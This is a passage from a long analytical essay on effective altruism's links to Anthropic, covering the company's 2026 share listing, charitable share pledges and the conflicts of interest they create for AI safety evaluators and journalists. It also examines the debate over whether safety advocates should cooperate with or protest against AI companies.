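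But the denials may protect less than they seem to. The memo's author ignored them, and Trump invited Amodei to dinner even though Amodei's ties hadn't changed. By then Anthropic was one of the most important companies in the country, which probably mattered more to Trump than anything Amodei had said about effective altruism.

The denials also make EA's influence harder to see. A journalist who accepts that EA is "not a theme" at Anthropic has less reason to ask who chose the trustees, or how a grantmaker's ideas got into the company's scaling policy. The answers are mostly public, but only someone who suspects a connection will look for them. The denials hurt the movement too, because if everyone respectable avoids the label, the public will mainly associate it with Bankman-Fried, and executives will have even more reason to avoid it.

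An executive could describe their ties to effective altruism without adopting the label. Daniela Amodei could have said that her husband had founded two of the movement's main organisations, that many colleagues shared its ideas, and that she did not consider herself a member. Disclosing such ties carries some risk, since OpenAI's lawyer later used those that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 against the directors who fired Altman.

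An innocent explanation for the denials is that people's views changed, or the movement did. Amodei signed a promise about global poverty at about 27, before EA was the name of an organised movement. He could have kept his views on charity but disagreed with what the movement became. People often drop labels they used in their twenties, and others don't usually assume they are hiding something.

The timing makes it difficult to check whether their views really changed. CNN reports that Anthropic's founders distanced themselves from the movement especially after Bankman-Fried's downfall, when anyone worried about their reputation would have done the same. Amodei's "sympathetic" remark also dates from after the collapse of FTX. Letters or interviews from before November 2022 in which the founders criticised EA or declined to join it would be good evidence of a real change. Without them, the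 most likely explanation is that the Amodeis did lose some of their attachment to the movement, and that it also became much more convenient to say so.

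## Donations from AI shares and the independence of those who receive them

Donors connected with effective altruism provided most of Anthropic's money in its first two years. By November 2026, Anthropic, its founders and its employees had promised to give away about 3 billion shares, worth roughly $249 billion at the listing price of $83. Some of that money will probably go to groups that test AI models, report on AI companies or campaign for laws to regulate them. Those groups would then depend on donors whose wealth falls if the companies have to slow down.

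### Three promises

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and put 846.8 million shares into it, 5% of the total. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic therefore still controls the shares, and no charity owns any until the fund gives some away. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported that the company had not yet said who would run the fund, who could receive money or when.

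Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50%, but it doesn't have to. If the starting point is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the first increase would come at $124.50 a share, when that 2% would be worth about $42 billion. Anthropic says the fund will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns. Anthropic can still spend other money on these, as it did when it gave $40 million to Public First Action.

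The second promise is a donation programme that about half of Anthropic's employees have joined. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge to charity, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Anthropic set out these matching terms in plan documents filed with its prospectus. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for its giving.

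Some employees may have felt pushed to pledge shares to charity. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) recounts a former employee's memory of a job interview in which Anthropic asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, but resigned before he received any shares.

The founders' promise is the largest and the least binding. All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, but the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could sue a founder who changed their mind. A founder who kept the promise would give up very little power, because founders keep their say over the special voting share as long as they hold 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

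### What the promises are worth

The table values each promise at the listing price and at the closing price on 23 November. The employee figures are the least certain, and are based on TechCrunch's estimates, relayed by Canelakes, that at $95 a share employees had pledged about $23 billion and would receive about $53 billion in matches. The founders' figure is 80% of the 1.69 billion shares they held before the listing.

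| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $87.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70.3 billion | $74.2 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 242 million | $20.1 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Anthropic's match | 558 million | $46.3 billion | $48.9 billion |
| Founders' pledge | 1,352 million | $112.2 billion | $118.5 billion |
| Total | 2,999 million | $248.9 billion | $262.8 billion |

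Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the total by about $3 billion, so the $4.64 difference between the two prices is worth about $14 billion. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion in grants since 2014, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. A small change in the share price can therefore change the total by more than Coefficient Giving has directed in twelve years.

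Even the $8 billion figure may be too high for Coefficient Giving. Its total was more than $4 billion a year earlier, and Tuna and Moskovitz gave about $600 million in their 2025 financial year, so it is unlikely to have paid out another $4 billion since. The newer figure probably includes money it has promised but not yet paid, or gifts from other donors.

If Anthropic failed, most of the promised money would disappear. But charities could probably keep what they had already received, unlike some recipients of FTX's grants, because Anthropic's shares are backed by a real business.

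### When the money can move

Most shareholders can't sell their Anthropic shares until 17 May 2027, 180 days after the prospectus of 18 November 2026, though the restriction could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders can sell some of their shares at around the 180-day mark, but may have to wait until 18 November 2027 to sell the rest, or until the third-quarter results if those come first.

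The founders already have cash from selling about $2 billion of shares in the listing. In February 2026 Anthropic also let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, Transformer reported. There is no public total for how much of this money has gone to charity.

The gifts Anthropic has announced are far smaller. In November it pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a local charity and a firefighters' toy programme. That money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI.

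None of these gifts looks much like effective altruism, since donors who follow GiveWell would usually send the money to poorer countries. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has said that at least one founder also plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Such a gift could help Anthropic's relations with an administration that has attacked the company for its ties to effective altruism.

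Charities have started acting on promised donations before the money arrives. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work." GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has been building a supply chain for cheap handsets to reach many more people. Both are taking a risk on Anthropic's share price, though GiveDirectly's phones will be useful whoever pays for the transfers.

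### How a generous donor can have a conflict of interest

A donor who plans to keep none of the money can still have a conflict of interest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer at Anthropic has pledged shares worth $10 million and the company's match will bring the total to $40 million. A nonprofit she supports tests Anthropic's new model and reports that it is dangerous. Anthropic delays the launch, its share price falls by 20%, and the total donation shrinks to $32 million. If she had planned to spend the lost $8 million on malaria nets, she has a humanitarian reason to wish the report had been milder.

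The nonprofit has a problem too if most of its budget comes from donors like her, because its director knows that a harsh report could reduce next year's income even if nobody takes offence. Few directors would hide clear proof of danger. But many test results are ambiguous, and the director then has to decide how to word them, what to test next and whether to recommend a delay. The donors could influence all three decisions without contacting the director.

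Donations can also change which groups grow. If Anthropic's employees give to a group that helps companies test their models, but not to one that wants a law against training larger models, the first group can hire more researchers and brief more politicians. This could happen even if both groups were honest and every donor supported the work she believed in.

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, has pointed out that many employees have friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could still get most of its income from the company's shareholders.

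Critics think the effect is already visible. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests." A funder might also refuse because it thinks protests don't work, so the refusal alone is weak evidence for her claim. Stronger evidence would be groups losing their funding after they recommended strict limits on AI companies.

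The best reply to the critics is that many of these donors are afraid of AI. Hundreds of Anthropic employees signed the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow it down, and someone who thinks AI could kill everyone should care much more about an accurate warning than about $8 million. Such donors may be more willing to pay for good testing than donors who know little about AI. The reply is weaker for employees who think the world is safer if Anthropic wins, because they could sincerely believe that a report that damages the company makes everyone less safe.

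### Moskovitz's shares

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, had this conflict of interest years before the company's employees became rich, because Open Philanthropy was spending his fortune on AI safety research and policy. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." They own no part of OpenAI.

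Forbes India valued the shares at about $500 million in November 2025. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between its funding round in late 2025 and the listing, so if the nonprofit kept all the shares, they could now be worth as much as $4 billion.

The couple gave up the shares, so they can no longer get richer by treating Anthropic leniently. But the amount they can give away still rises and falls with the company's share price. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who runs it or whether it has sold any shares. Selling all the shares in November 2025 would have removed the conflict of interest, but might have cost charities up to $3.5 billion.

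### Refusing the money or disclosing it

METR, which has six researchers working inside Anthropic, has the strictest rule. *Why donate?* says METR cannot accept donations made by, or "at the direction of", employees of frontier AI companies. An earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes s quick takes*, said METR would take gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The post also said that high salaries at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit, so turning down employees' money is a sacrifice.

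The words "at the direction of" cover donations made through donor-advised funds. These are accounts run by a charity, which legally owns the money while the donor recommends where it should go. Without those words, an employee could give through such a fund and say that the charity made the donation.

METR's rule still leaves gaps. Its donation page doesn't mention former employees, who may own just as many shares. It is also unclear whether the rule covers an employee who gives to a general AI safety fund whose managers then choose METR. METR acknowledges that it still depends on the companies for access to their models and free use of them. That access is harder to replace than a donor, because only Anthropic can let METR test an unreleased Claude.

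Donor-advised funds can both reduce a conflict of interest and hide it. An Anthropic employee who puts shares into one can't take them back, and if the charity that runs the fund sells them, the money no longer depends on Anthropic's success. But she still recommends who receives it, and can usually ask the charity not to name her. The law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so it could stay in the account for years.

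Journalists mostly rely on disclosure. Transformer, a publication about AI, is funded by Coefficient Giving and others. According to its *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders have no say in which stories it writes and don't review them, and it tells readers when a story involves a funder. It did so several times in its article about Anthropic employees' donations. Disclosure helps readers judge what Transformer publishes, but they can't tell whether it avoided a story that might have upset a funder.

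Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, also pays early-career reporters up to $50,000 to spend nine months in a newsroom. TIME, Bloomberg and The Verge have had Tarbell fellows, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Tarbell refuses anonymous donations above $10,000, but that rule does not limit how much of its budget can come from one named donor.

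In 2025, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News that Tarbell paid a reporter on one of the network's stories. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes the company's objection that one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that NBC disclosed the connection. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write.

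OpenAI had a fair point about the connection, though a story can be accurate whoever pays the reporter. Independence would be a harder question if Anthropic employees became major donors to AI journalism, because a story that embarrassed Anthropic could cost them money and one that embarrassed OpenAI could help their company. Readers would need to know a donor's name and which company's shares the donor held.

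### What happened when companies paid academics

Tobacco companies showed how an industry can influence research without inventing results. They funded a research council that by 1986 had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) recounts how lawyers turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The council preferred to fund other subjects, including whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. Much of the research was good, but it drew attention away from cigarettes.

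Abdalla and Abdalla then looked at technology companies' ties to 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those whose funding they could establish, 52% had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies, as had 58% of those who had published on the ethics of AI. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate school, the figures rose to 84% and 97%.

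These figures show that ties were common, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions, because Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the findings of professors who took company money with those of professors who didn't. They studied only four elite universities, and could not find out whether 118 of the professors had received direct funding. They also counted ties from any point in a career. About 58% of professors who wrote about AI ethics had received direct funding, roughly the same share as among AI professors in general.

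The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, as Abdalla and Abdalla admit. Tobacco companies wanted to hide a danger, while many of Anthropic's employees talk openly about one. The employees will also choose for themselves where to give, without company lawyers approving each grant. In both cases, though, donors can influence which questions researchers ask. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that keeping industry money out is better than disclosing it, which supports METR's approach over Transformer's.

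### Neglected causes and private power

The best argument for the windfall is that it could help people and animals that attract little money now. Peter Singer called it a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. If the founders kept their promise and gave a tenth of the money to global health, the gift would be worth about $11 billion at the listing price, more than Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes. Smaller fields could change even faster. The Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research into the welfare of wild animals, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

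Kathleen Stock is more suspicious, arguing that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that what benefits them also benefits everyone. By that argument, an Anthropic employee with doubts about a new model could tell herself that launching it will raise the share price and pay for more malaria nets. She might find that reasoning tempting, but it would be a poor reason to take a serious risk with other people's lives.

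The other objection is that too few people would decide how the money is used. Dario Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society," yet if the founders keep their pledges, seven people will choose what to do with more than $100 billion. If the Public Benefit Fund pays workers who lose their jobs to AI, Anthropic will also be deciding who deserves help, a decision elected governments normally make. Elon Musk, who runs a competitor, suggested giving the shares directly to the public, which would at least let the recipients decide how to spend the money.

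The conflict of interest matters much less when donations buy malaria nets than when they fund oversight of AI companies. Researchers can measure whether nets save lives, and the answer doesn't affect Anthropic's share price. It is much harder to measure whether a safety test or a new law prevents a catastrophe, and donors with Anthropic shares could lose money if either one slows the company down.

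Evaluators and advocates who want to avoid Anthropic money have some other possible funders. In 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched a $500 million programme called Humanity AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). It will run for five years and also cover education, the humanities, labour and democracy, so only part of roughly $100 million a year could go to testing dangerous models. Governments could pay for more of that work, but they would have to let the evaluators criticise official policy.

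## Cooperate with the companies or oppose them: the dispute over strategy

Many people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe depend on AI companies for models, jobs or information, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR, for example, depends on Anthropic for access to Claude. The AI safety community has argued for years about whether to maintain good relations with the companies. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, including a researcher who had worked at the company until September.

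### The case for staying friends

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties. He thought AI safety worked like that. People who feared advanced AI had founded, financed and joined the companies building it, and his readers kept asking why these people didn't fight the companies instead.

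Alexander thought safety advocates would lose a lot by fighting the companies. The companies employed large safety teams, paid them well and let them study the latest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but a campaign to stop their research might make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies might also agree to partial measures. He knew of one team that was asking them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and the companies were listening.

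He also worried that a campaign would hurt the wrong companies. Shame works best on people who can feel it, and he thought those people were mostly at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down, or their worried employees quit, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. (He made up the dates, and accepted that a much longer delay might change the answer.)

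This argument depends on the careful companies staying careful, and Alexander didn't sound confident that they would. He half-jokingly predicted that Anthropic would end up building the kind of technology its founders had warned about. If he is right, going easy on Anthropic would improve safety less than the argument assumes.

His point about access has held up better. One person quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* said research can feel "less relevant if you don't have model access." The friendship also rests on shared beliefs as well as tactics. *The broader fossil fuel community*, a reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong, points out that safety researchers and the people building AI are much closer philosophically than environmentalists and oil companies. Both groups hope technology will eventually make the world far better.

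### What friendship can cost

Someone who needs a company's permission for her next experiment has a reason to soften her criticism of the last one, even if nobody at the company threatens her. Friendship can also stop people from considering some ideas. Grace wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on discussing a slowdown in her part of the AI safety community. She wrote that people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She suspected that some of them were uncomfortable opposing other people's projects.

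Critics also think that safety-minded people make the race look respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a 2025 debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried, but said of the company that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI." *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that companies can use their safety research to attract idealistic engineers and avoid stricter rules.

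Anthropic's scaling policy helped the company argue for a weaker SB 1047, but it also gave legislators something to copy into law.

Some people go further and call the companies' warnings a marketing trick. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with no company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He is probably right that the leaders mean what they say, but Shapira's objection doesn't depend on anyone lying, because sincere people can also make a dangerous industry look respectable.

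### Is it really a race?

Alexander's fear of handing the lead to someone worse assumes that AI development is a race in which each company has to keep going because the others will. Grace tested this assumption with three simple games in which two players decide whether to build advanced AI. Building it costs 1 unit.

The first game is an ordinary arms race, in which a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the second, if anyone builds, both players are destroyed and lose 10 units each. In the third, building has a 50% chance of destroying both players, and if they survive, the arms race rules apply. The table shows your average gain or loss.

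| What the players do | Arms race | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player's best move is to build, whether or not the rival builds. In the second game, building means certain destruction, so the best move is never to build. In the third, it is to copy the rival. If the rival builds, the player loses 6 by building and 10 by waiting, but if the rival waits, the player loses 1 by building and nothing by waiting.

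If *p* is the probability that building destroys everyone, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p* on average, so a player whose rival waits does better to wait too once *p* is above 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and waiting is worth −10, so the player does better to build too unless *p* is above 90%. Anywhere between those two figures, not only at 50%, each player would wait if she could be sure that the other would.

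Few people think the danger is as high as 45%, but that threshold assumes extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, and the rival waits, then waiting is the better choice once *p* is above about 8%. The median researcher in the surveys Grace cited put the risk of extinction at 5–10%.

The companies would then be in an easier position than the prisoner's dilemma to which Axios compared them, because each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. Public statements like the employees' letter of July 2026 could therefore do more good. But a company that puts the danger at 1% would still build no matter what its rivals did. The games also assume that a second builder adds no danger, which is one of the main things Anthropic's critics dispute.

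Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, a rival puts everything into speed, an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of your safety work also protects the rival's AI. You do best by working only on safety and letting the rival win, because its AI will still be half as safe as it could be. Grace didn't consider the model very realistic, and the result depends on the rival using your research. That dependence is a good reason to keep talking to the companies, but not to build a competing AI.

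She also argued that restraint has precedents. Countries have held back human cloning without an explicit agreement. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. The vaccine example also shows that caution can do great harm. Cloning never had a large industry with paying customers, so it is weak evidence of whether governments could stop one.

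Alexander asked whether the safety community should keep its alliance with the companies or "turn against them." Grace objected to treating calls for caution as a betrayal. She wrote that the companies might punish people who made such calls, but that this would be a practical risk, not a moral one, since nobody has a right to endanger the world. In 2022 she had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI down. Four years later, a local television station quoted her in its report on the protests outside Anthropic.

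### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop companies training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. It lobbies politicians and holds protests. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, it forbids its members to break the law. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said its protests are often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting."

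Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence. Its members use non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking doors. One of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, was arrested for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and asked Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*).

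Michael Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London the same week, with a more modest demand. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. This is the promise that would help in Grace's third game, and a company gives up little by making it, because it has to stop only if its competitors do. A year later Amodei was calling for companies to agree on limits, though there is no evidence that a hunger strike influenced him.

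Confrontation also carries risks that a group can't fully control. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. The researcher Anton Leicht has argued that a popular movement could tie reasonable safety organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters," and that simple slogans could crowd out workable policies.

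### Evidence from other movements

Leicht fears the opposite of the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes a moderate one look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read descriptions of a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, such as animal rights. The researchers kept the first description the same and varied the second.

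When the second group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more, apparently because it seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme aims alone didn't have this effect. This suggests that Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI more than Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does.

Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, may be a real-world example. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said it had failed. But Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told Transformer that the protests drew much more attention to insulation and that more moderate groups then won policy changes. Other factors affect energy policy, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

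Neither case applies neatly to AI. The people in the experiments had nothing at stake and could easily tell the two groups apart. An executive may treat all of his company's critics as one group, and a political opponent has good reason to do so. The September 2026 White House memo, for example, tied worries about AI to shrimp welfare. The effect is more likely to help with voters and legislators than with the managers of an AI company.

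Campaigns against cages for hens are closer to what AI activists are trying to do, because they pressure companies directly. Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities studied them in *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent* (2019). He estimated how many chickens the companies' welfare promises covered, how many promises the companies would keep and how long the effects would last, then compared this with what campaigners had spent. The range is wide because he had to guess at some of these numbers. Even nine years per dollar is impressive, but the estimate doesn't measure how much better the chickens' lives became.

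Cage-free egg campaigns had advantages that AI activists lack. A restaurant chain can switch to cage-free eggs and keep selling the same meals, but Anthropic can't give up frontier models without losing most of its business. Outsiders can also check whether hens are caged far more easily than they can check how a company trains its next model.

The method might still work for narrower demands, such as letting independent evaluators publish their findings. Campaigners usually targeted the companies that bought eggs rather than the farms that produced them. AI activists could likewise ask a bank or hospital to use only models that an independent evaluator has tested. Such a customer could switch to another model much more easily than Anthropic could stop making models.

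Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which combined allies in Parliament with a popular movement and beat a powerful industry. But that campaign took 20 years, from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the law of 1807, and campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years would need to win much faster.

### The break with Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed the "MisAnthropic Statement." The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, weakening its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. Open Philanthropy had funded the center, so the movement's money had helped to build both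 Anthropic and one of its critics.

The signatories had different aims. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, alongside the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed. People who want to speed up AI and people who want to stop it can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical without giving the company a clear demand to meet.

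Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." He didn't say how many, and nobody seems to have surveyed the field on this.

His acquaintances could be right even if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has a 60% chance of being the first to build self-improving AI and, if it is first, a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A less careful rival has a 20% chance of being first and, if it is, a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Anthropic would then be more likely to cause a disaster than the rival, at 6% compared with 4%. Anthropic's defenders usually compare how careful the companies are, while these critics care more about which company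 will build self-improving AI first.

Two protests took place on 19 November. Speakers at the first, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without people doing the work. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the building's entrance, and police arrested four of them at the owner's request, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, citing The Guardian, put the crowd at about three dozen by 11:00, while other outlets counted more than 100 over the day. Both figures are far smaller than Anthropic's staff of about 5,000.

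Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, wanted the company to lobby governments for a complete ban and work with its competitors to achieve it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. An Anthropic spokesperson didn't address the demand for a ban, but told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top" on safety and remained "true to our vision." Earlier, a spokesperson had told City AM that the industry should find a lawful way to pace the release of powerful models, as reported in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But a company could release models slowly while its AI systems improved each other quickly in private.

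Anthropic and the protesters agree on more than this exchange suggests. In its prospectus, Anthropic said that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design their successors without supervision. They disagree about how much supervision is enough. By September, Claude was making over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, and Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anyone drafting a ban would need to specify whether it applies when people still choose the experiments but AI does most of the work. If the ban covers only systems with no human involvement, Anthropic could probably comply without changing much.

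### Can the two strategies help each other?

Outside pressure can help employees win arguments. In the autumn of 2026, the press obtained a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted, and critics objected that it would override too much state law. Within days Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised to revise that part and make clear that states would keep an important role. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi thought Anthropic was fixing details without admitting what was wrong with the bill. Still, the public criticism would have made it much easier for any employee who had privately raised the same objection to win the argument.

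Criticism didn't end the conversation either, as Alexander had feared it might. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, published nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct. thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered him directly and at length, listing safety decisions he said had been costly. But an evaluator who made the same complaints would be risking more than Calvin, who didn't need Anthropic's models to do his job.

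Former employees also connect the two strategies. Reporters listened to Coxon and Kokotajlo partly because they had worked at the companies they were criticising. But their knowledge will go out of date, and when they left, they lost the chance to object in meetings.

Pressure can also make an insider's job harder. A manager who sees an employee's friends protesting outside may wonder whether she will leak something, and stop inviting her to meetings where she could have objected. Two of the employees OpenAI fired that autumn attributed their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, though OpenAI disputed this. David Krueger, who runs a group that raises awareness of AI risk, said some Anthropic employees had "really drunk the Kool-Aid," an insult that is unlikely to persuade them.

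Insiders can also hinder outsiders. A legislator who doesn't want to regulate AI can cite Anthropic's safety team as proof that experts have the problem under control. Employees could reduce that harm by saying publicly that their work isn't enough without a law. They also have a selfish reason to say so, because a law binding every company would take away their managers' best excuse for refusing to slow down.

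Pressure and persuasion work best together when a company can ease the pressure by making a concession. Campaigners for hens could stop attacking a restaurant chain once it promised to buy cage-free eggs, so an employee who favoured the change could tell her boss it would end the bad publicity. Someone at Anthropic could make the same argument for supporting a ban on recursive self-improvement, if the people demanding one were willing to give the company credit for it. The argument wouldn't apply to Stop AI, which would keep protesting until Anthropic stopped building frontier models.
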